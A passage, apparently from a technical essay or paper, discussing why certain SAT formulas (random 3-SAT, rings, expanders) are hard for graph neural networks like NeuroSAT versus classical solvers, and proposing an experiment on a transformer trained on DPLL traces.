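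Random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold pose almost no such obstacle, since about three rounds of the basic test usually separate the literals well enough to allow a satisfying assignment. Yet these formulas are among the hardest of their size for a solver, while the ring is easy for a solver but impossible for NeuroSAT. A formula can therefore be hard for a graph network because of limits on what the network can represent, as well as because of the search required. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* draws a similar distinction between the difficulty of learning to represent formulas with many long-range dependencies and the difficulty of solving them.

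If the language models failed because they were not searching, solver hardness may still be the right measure for a network that does search. A transformer trained on DPLL traces, like those of Pan and colleagues, is a good test case because its intended method is known. It should train on equal numbers of small expanders and small rings, so that both are familiar, and then be tested on larger ones. If it has learned DPLL, its traces should grow much faster on expanders than on rings, and its accuracy should fall first on expanders. If it succeeds equally on both at large sizes, that would suggest another method, such as adding up the charges, while failing equally on both would point to trouble with length or to guessing.
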